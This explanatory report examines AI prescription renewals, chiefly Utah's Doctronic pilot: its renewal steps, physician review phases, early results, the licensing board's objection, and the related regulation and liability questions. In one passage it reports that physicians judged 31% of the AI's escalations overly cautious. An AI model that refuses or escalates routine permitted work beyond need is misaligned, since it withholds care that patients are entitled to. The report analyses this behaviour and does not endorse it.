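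The preferred display after an escalation depended on why the AI was uncertain.

| Reason for uncertainty | Competing options with confidence scores | Clinical data only, no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Several treatments are reasonable | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| The AI has seen too few similar patients | 36.9% | 46.9% |

Clinicians may not make better decisions with the display they prefer. In experiments by Sivaraman and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues, neither listing options nor withholding wrong scores clearly improved treatment decisions compared with no AI.

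Finally, respondents rated from 0 to 5 how responsible each of five parties was after an AI's new prescription had caused a serious reaction. On average, they assigned more responsibility to the developer, regulator and health system than to the clinician and patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed the case and agreed with it. Respondents assigned patients the least responsibility in every scenario, even though the patients had consented to the use of AI.

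LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept liability when a system reveals its uncertainty and lets them decide. Their design doesn't establish this, because the AI reported its confidence in the same scenarios in which a clinician reviewed the case. Respondents may hold clinicians responsible for the decisions they make whether or not the AI reports its confidence. Most respondents worked in one university-associated hospital system, so the percentages may not hold for US prescribers generally.

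### How a renewal works in Utah

Utah is testing AI prescription renewals, the category with the most support. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can try out AI products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers renewals by Doctronic, a company that combines an AI health assistant with video visits to doctors. Although it is titled a draft, the agreement has signatures dated 23 and 24 October 2025, and the public launch followed in January 2026.

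A renewal has six steps:

1. The patient creates an account, acknowledges that they are dealing with AI and proves their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. Doctronic queries Surescripts, a network that supplies pharmacy dispensing records. If there is a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
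4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, symptoms, other medicines, recent illnesses and any monitoring tests.
5. The AI either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It must escalate complex cases, conflicting information and signs of a complication.
6. The pharmacist learns that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

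The AI cannot start a drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances, such as most opioids. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list also leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Both of the 81-year-old woman's prescriptions qualify, because several statins and apixaban are on the list. For the statin, the six steps cover most of what a doctor would ask. For apixaban, suppose she still takes 5 mg twice daily although her weight has fallen from 64 kg to 58 kg. Her bottle and the dispensing record would both correctly show 5 mg, but neither would show that this is now twice the dose she should have. The agreement's list of questions doesn't include weight. If the AI asked about it anyway, it could escalate the case but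 not halve the dose.

Excluding drugs that need routine monitoring may be less cautious than it sounds, because it rules out warfarin, whose regular blood test can reveal a wrong dose, and allows apixaban, which has no such routine test.

### Whether the AI needs the full record

A dispensing record does not include recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings or a specialist's note stopping a drug. In their memorandum of 6 May, Utah officials considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or arrange a video visit. They instead recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to accept one of the two, and to record the reason if a patient declined.

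The officials argued mainly that a strict rule would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. They also pointed out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without a prescriber's authorization. But an emergency refill covers a gap in supply, while the pilot may renew the same drug more than once before the patient sees a clinician. The officials acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment.

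They also reasoned that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most. Apixaban is a clear exception, and the same memorandum treats it as one. It proposes that before every refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting painkillers and planned procedures, and escalate if the patient answers yes to any question. Doctronic would also need current laboratory results on file, and a physician would see the patient at about 90 days and review the case twice a year after that.

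Someone could weigh the woman at those visits. The proposed screening questions would not reveal her weight loss, since she could truthfully answer no to all of them and still be taking twice the right dose.

### How many renewals a physician reviews

Published accounts of the pilot disagree about how much physicians review. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relies on a Politico report, describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase. The signed agreement has different terms:

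| Phase | Renewals covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients in total | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state can amend these terms in writing, but its April 2026 description of the phases follows the same pattern.

Requiring 250 prescriptions per class would mean 2,250 reviews, because the agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, whereas requiring 250 patients in total would mean far fewer per class. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug and requests were spread evenly across the list, six or seven patients would be taking one of the five drugs that prevent clots, and about one would be taking apixaban. If physicians found no serious errors in all 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be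 as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. If they found none among seven patients on anti-clotting drugs, the rate for those drugs could be as high as 35%.

Real requests won't be spread evenly across drugs, but the total number of reviews is still too small to test the high-risk drugs on the list. A better rule would be to count reviews separately for each high-risk drug and keep that drug in phase one until it had enough reviews.

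### The first five months

Before the launch, the main evidence was Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, since most of those patients had a new complaint, while a renewal is for a drug the patient already takes.

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot itself. As Fierce Healthcare reports them, the AI advised renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these agreed with 91%, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. For every 1,000 requests, that means roughly:

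| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI advised renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second physician approved | 43 |
| AI advised renewal and neither physician approved | 22 |
| AI did not advise renewal | 280 |

The 91% is fairer than the 97%, because a second physician looked at a renewal only if the first had questioned it. The AI therefore got a second chance at agreement on those renewals, but no second physician could object to the 655 that the first had approved.

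Even that figure measures agreement under favourable conditions. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked the woman her weight, her reviewer would have had no reason to question the dose. The reviewers may also have anchored on the AI's recommendation, as the reviewer in the NHS medication study apparently did. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, but this would also be expected if they and the AI overlooked the same problems.

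According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after the launch, Doctronic graded none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But an outside team found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system could exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

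Physicians considered 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, however, quotes state officials as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Their caution makes sense because a looser threshold would also let through some cases that physicians had been right to take over, and the published figures don't show how many.

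In phase three, physicians would review too few renewals to catch most of the doubtful ones. A random sample of 5–10% would include one or two of the 22 renewals in every 1,000 that neither physician approved.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and benefit, and that patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

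State officials refused the next day, replying in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the board's objection only for phase one. The board worried mainly about what would happen once physicians stopped approving each prescription, and for that stage the officials relied on the AI's questions, its escalation rules and later sampling.

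Many human renewals fall short of the ideal the board described, as the officials' later memorandum pointed out, but that doesn't show that the AI is safe. An efficient system could also remove a side benefit of renewals. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello, notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can reveal a worsening condition.

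Since the letter, the state has started an independent evaluation of the pilot and formed a working group with the board. According to the state's slides, the pilot now has one fewer drug, clearer liability terms and stronger requirements for records and continuity of care. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs were removed. The May memorandum had proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms.

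Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal that Doctronic's AI handled. The agreement initially ran for 12 months, until 24 October 2026, and could be extended once by up to a year. HealthDay reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the programme.

### Utah's newer pilots

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI write new prescriptions. Nolla Health's app scans the patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a physician will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI sends them, review those for the next 400 patients weekly after they are sent, and then review at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

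Few clinicians in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues supported new prescriptions by AI, even for low-risk drugs. Under the checking rule, however, starting an acne cream is an easier case than renewing apixaban. The cream's usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and which lead most of them to stop using it. A system that can't start drugs is therefore not always safer than one that can, because safety also depends on which drugs each may handle.

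Another new pilot, August AI, resembles Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a system that issues refills of 30 to 90 days to stable adults after checking dispensing records and screening for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. Limiting the service to stable patients fits the evidence that AI does worse with complex ones, provided the system can identify who is stable. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

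### A transplant drug with a physician's veto

Much riskier drugs may also be candidates for autonomous prescribing if a clinician can step in. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing, by Chen, Cao and colleagues in 2025. The patients had received transplants from half-matched donors, whose immune cells may attack the recipient's body, a complication called graft-versus-host disease. An algorithm analysed laboratory results and prescribed a drug to suppress the immune system, and a physician could veto the prescription.

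Suppressing immunity too much exposes the patient to infection, and suppressing it too little may allow the disease to develop, so either mistake could be very serious. This drug would clearly not qualify for Utah's list. But the patients were under specialist care and had frequent tests, so doctors had current data and a good chance of noticing problems early.

A veto is a weaker check than required approval because the prescription goes ahead unless the doctor objects, so errors can get through when she is busy. Requiring her approval prevents this but delays treatment until she responds. A veto makes sense when delay is more dangerous than the AI's likely mistakes, which may be true of a fast-moving complication.

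Counting vetoes would not show how well physicians spot mistakes, because they may also stop sound prescriptions, as physicians did in the mock intensive care ward. Researchers would need an independent assessment of both the prescriptions physicians stopped and those they let through. Good outcomes in such a trial would also be weak evidence for removing the physicians, because the algorithm and the physicians would have produced them together.

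### Insulin within limits set by a clinician

UpDoc's software gives patients instructions for adjusting their insulin within limits that a clinician has set. Suppose a doctor prescribes 10 units each night and allows an increase of 2 units every three days while the morning glucose is too high, up to 30 units. She also sets the software to stop and contact her if a reading is dangerously low. Under this plan, the software works out each dose from the patient's readings without the doctor's approval.

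This AI has more freedom than Doctronic because it can change a dose, but the doctor has set a maximum dose to limit the harm from a mistake. The software can't recommend 60 units, however badly it misjudges a reading. A dose below the maximum can still be unsafe, and 28 units could be far too much for a patient who has stopped eating. Insulin's effect on glucose appears quickly, which helps reveal a wrong dose as long as the patient measures and reports glucose correctly.

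LaRocco and colleagues state that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared no autonomous AI prescribing service. A clearance for UpDoc would not contradict this, because the FDA has previously cleared software that adjusts insulin under a clinician's prescription, which is a narrower task than deciding that a patient needs insulin. A clinic considering such a product should check the intended use in its clearance for the type of insulin, the patients covered and who sets the limits, because the word "cleared" in a company's advertising doesn't specify these.

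| System | What the AI decides | What limits it | When a clinician can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Whether to renew at the same dose | Drug list and escalation rules | Before issue in phase one, mostly afterwards later |
| Nolla | Which acne treatment to start | Eight creams and gels | Before issue for 100 patients, then afterwards |
| Transplant algorithm | Whether to give an immune-suppressing drug | One drug for one complication | Before treatment, by veto |
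| UpDoc | The next insulin dose | Range set for each patient | When setting the plan or after an escalation |

### What the rules require of the person checking

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must advise a health professional and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on it. The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies this exemption. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the guidance defines more clearly which software is exempt and places autonomous agents under FDA regulation.

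The exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the reasons, but that gives little assurance that anyone will. In the UK study of antibiotic decisions, clinicians seldom opened the AI's explanations.

A renewal system that deals directly with patients and acts on its own doesn't fit the exemption, but the FDA has not intervened in Utah's pilot. Becker's Hospital Review reports that in January the agency declined to take a position and told Politico the matter was outside its remit. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The state's agreement is therefore the main check on the pilot in practice.

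H.R. 238, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if both a state and the FDA authorize it. LaRocco and colleagues describe the requirement as authorization by either one. The bill would settle whether an AI may legally prescribe, but not how often it should escalate, which patients it may treat or how current its information must be.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with reliance more directly. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them (which the article calls automation bias), disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Oversight must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, but the article doesn't require a person to approve every decision. A system that renews statin prescriptions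 without a clinician's approval might therefore comply if someone could monitor and stop it.

A hospital can easily meet Article 14's awareness requirement on paper. But the students tested by Lyell and colleagues often relied on faulty alerts despite a warning. A hospital that took Article 14 seriously would test whether its clinicians notice planted errors.

The EU has also postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported that, under an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, so it is more likely to apply to prescribing software.

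### How liability can distort reliance

A doctor who expects to be blamed more for one kind of error than the other has a reason to rely on AI too much or too little. With the invented harms used earlier for apixaban (60 units for following wrong advice and 40 for rejecting sound advice), a doctor who couldn't check the advice should reject it if the chance that it was wrong exceeded 40%. If she expected to be blamed for only half the harm from rejecting sound advice, she would reject it once that chance exceeded 25%. If she could blame the software for half the harm from following wrong advice, she would follow it until the chance reached 57%.

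Several clinicians in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues leaned towards rejection. One wrote that if clinicians were responsible at all for the AI's mistakes, they would never want to use it. But when a clinician had reviewed a case and agreed with the AI, respondents assigned the clinician slightly less responsibility if the AI had been highly confident (a difference of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5). If courts took a similar view, a doctor would be safer agreeing with a confident system than with a hesitant one, whether or not its confidence was calibrated.

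Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice, and it capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. These terms would limit what patients could recover after a mistake. Utah officials proposed deleting the malpractice provision and not applying the cap to renewals in the pilot, and the state's slides mention updated terms. The agreement preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies, and Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance.

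Under the agreement, the state also will not discipline a doctor for acting solely as the named prescriber on an AI's renewal, provided the doctor doesn't interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. This protection is reasonable for someone who had no part in the decision. But as the agreement is worded, a named prescriber who had doubts about the woman's apixaban and phoned to ask her weight could lose it.
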